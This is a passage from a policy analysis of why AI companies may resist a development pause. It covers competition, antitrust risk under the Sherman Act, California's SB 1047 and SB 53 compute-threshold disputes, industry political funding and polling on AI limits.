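Competition is the most obvious constraint on pausing. A company that pauses alone keeps paying for chips and staff while its customers look at newer models elsewhere. A joint limit would remove much of this pressure, but only if it covered every developer that could take those customers. Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and every Chinese developer are absent from the Paris Call, which suggests that such a limit would be hard to arrange voluntarily.

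Duties to shareholders probably constrain companies less than people often assume. American courts rarely overrule directors who make an informed decision in good faith, even when it lowers profit. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with the owners' financial interests. Shareholders can still sue over misleading statements about a pause, and investors can refuse to provide more money. Anthropic's long compute contracts probably constrain it more than either risk.

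Antitrust law is a more awkward obstacle, because it applies when companies agree with rivals to slow down together. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's call, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported their claim that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

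The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is among the clearest violations. Successful private plaintiffs can recover three times their damages. The subscribers' difficulty is proving that an agreement exists. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need facts suggesting an agreement, not just similar behavior by competitors. Executives who publicly support the same policy may simply share an opinion.

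Companies that signed a joint pause would face greater antitrust risk, and a safety motive might not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law assumes that competition is good for the public, and only Congress can decide otherwise. Companies that only exchanged safety research would have a stronger defence, since they would not be restricting what they sell.

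A limit imposed by law would largely avoid the antitrust problem. Companies would be obeying the government instead of making a private agreement, and American law generally protects them when they jointly lobby for such a rule. Antitrust therefore gives companies that want a limit a reason to prefer one set by government, and would be a poor excuse for refusing a treaty. An exemption for private talks looks less likely. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the idea in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

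### California's fight over 10²⁶ FLOP

The best-documented dispute over a compute threshold took place in California in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut the model down. Developers could have been sued if they failed to take care and a catastrophe followed. Unlike an internationally reserved tier, the bill would still have let companies develop models above the threshold. No known model had reached it at the time, so the bill mostly concerned future work.

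The companies objected to effects that are hard to estimate in dollars. OpenAI wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and argued that the federal government should make such rules. Meta warned that developers would stop releasing open models if they were held responsible for what other people did with them. Investors in start-ups expected small companies to struggle with the paperwork and legal risk. Anthropic objected to the state enforcing detailed rules before any harm had occurred.

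Wiener changed the bill several times in response.

| Provision | Earlier drafts | Version passed in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, or expected to perform as well as such a model | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million in computing costs |
| Modified models | No spending threshold | A company that modifies a model takes on the duties only if it spends over $10 million |
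| Standard developers must meet | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | No new division |
| False statements to the state | Possible perjury charges | Civil penalties only |
| Penalties before any harm | Broadly available | Mainly when a threat was imminent |

After the changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

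The compute threshold stayed at 10²⁶ throughout. Companies mostly fought over the duties attached to it and who would bear them. The new cost test made little difference at first, since a run of that size costs around $260 million at the prices used earlier. But if chips keep becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, the cost would fall below the test's $100 million cutoff in under four years. After that, the law would have covered only increasingly large runs, even though its compute threshold stayed the same.

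In 2025 California passed a milder law, SB 53, with the same compute threshold. Developers above it must report serious safety incidents, and those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish their safety plans. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic supported the bill. Companies seem willing to accept a compute threshold when crossing it has only minor consequences, but that gives little reason to expect them to accept a ban on work above it.

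Companies have also funded both sides of the wider fight over regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Brockman, raised over $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. These donations are better evidence of each company's leanings than a public letter, but they are tiny next to the trillion dollars or more of market value that a reserved tier might remove from Anthropic alone, so companies could afford to spend far more against a real ban.

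### Public support for limits

Polls usually find majorities in favour of limiting AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question.

| Survey | Sample | What people supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 American adults | A pause on some kinds of AI research | 51%, with 25% opposed |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Outlawing AI smarter than humans | 60% |
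| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or none ever | 64% |

ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for strict limits, so they had an interest in the result. The Future of Life Institute's figure also combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe, and these respondents might disagree about whether a treaty should ever expire. All four surveys came before the incidents and breakthroughs of 2026, which could have moved opinion either way.

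Polls on California's SB 1047 show how much wording can matter. The Center for AI Safety, which sponsored the bill, commissioned a poll in which 77% of Californians supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against when its question warned that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines and that companies might move jobs out of the state. Neither question summarised the bill fairly, but the 49-point gap in support gives some idea of how far support for a treaty could fall once opponents publicised its drawbacks.

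None of these surveys asked about a compute threshold, an international body with exclusive rights or the loss of a national AI programme. Only Gallup's question in the table required people to weigh safety against slower progress, and it did not specify how much slower progress would be.
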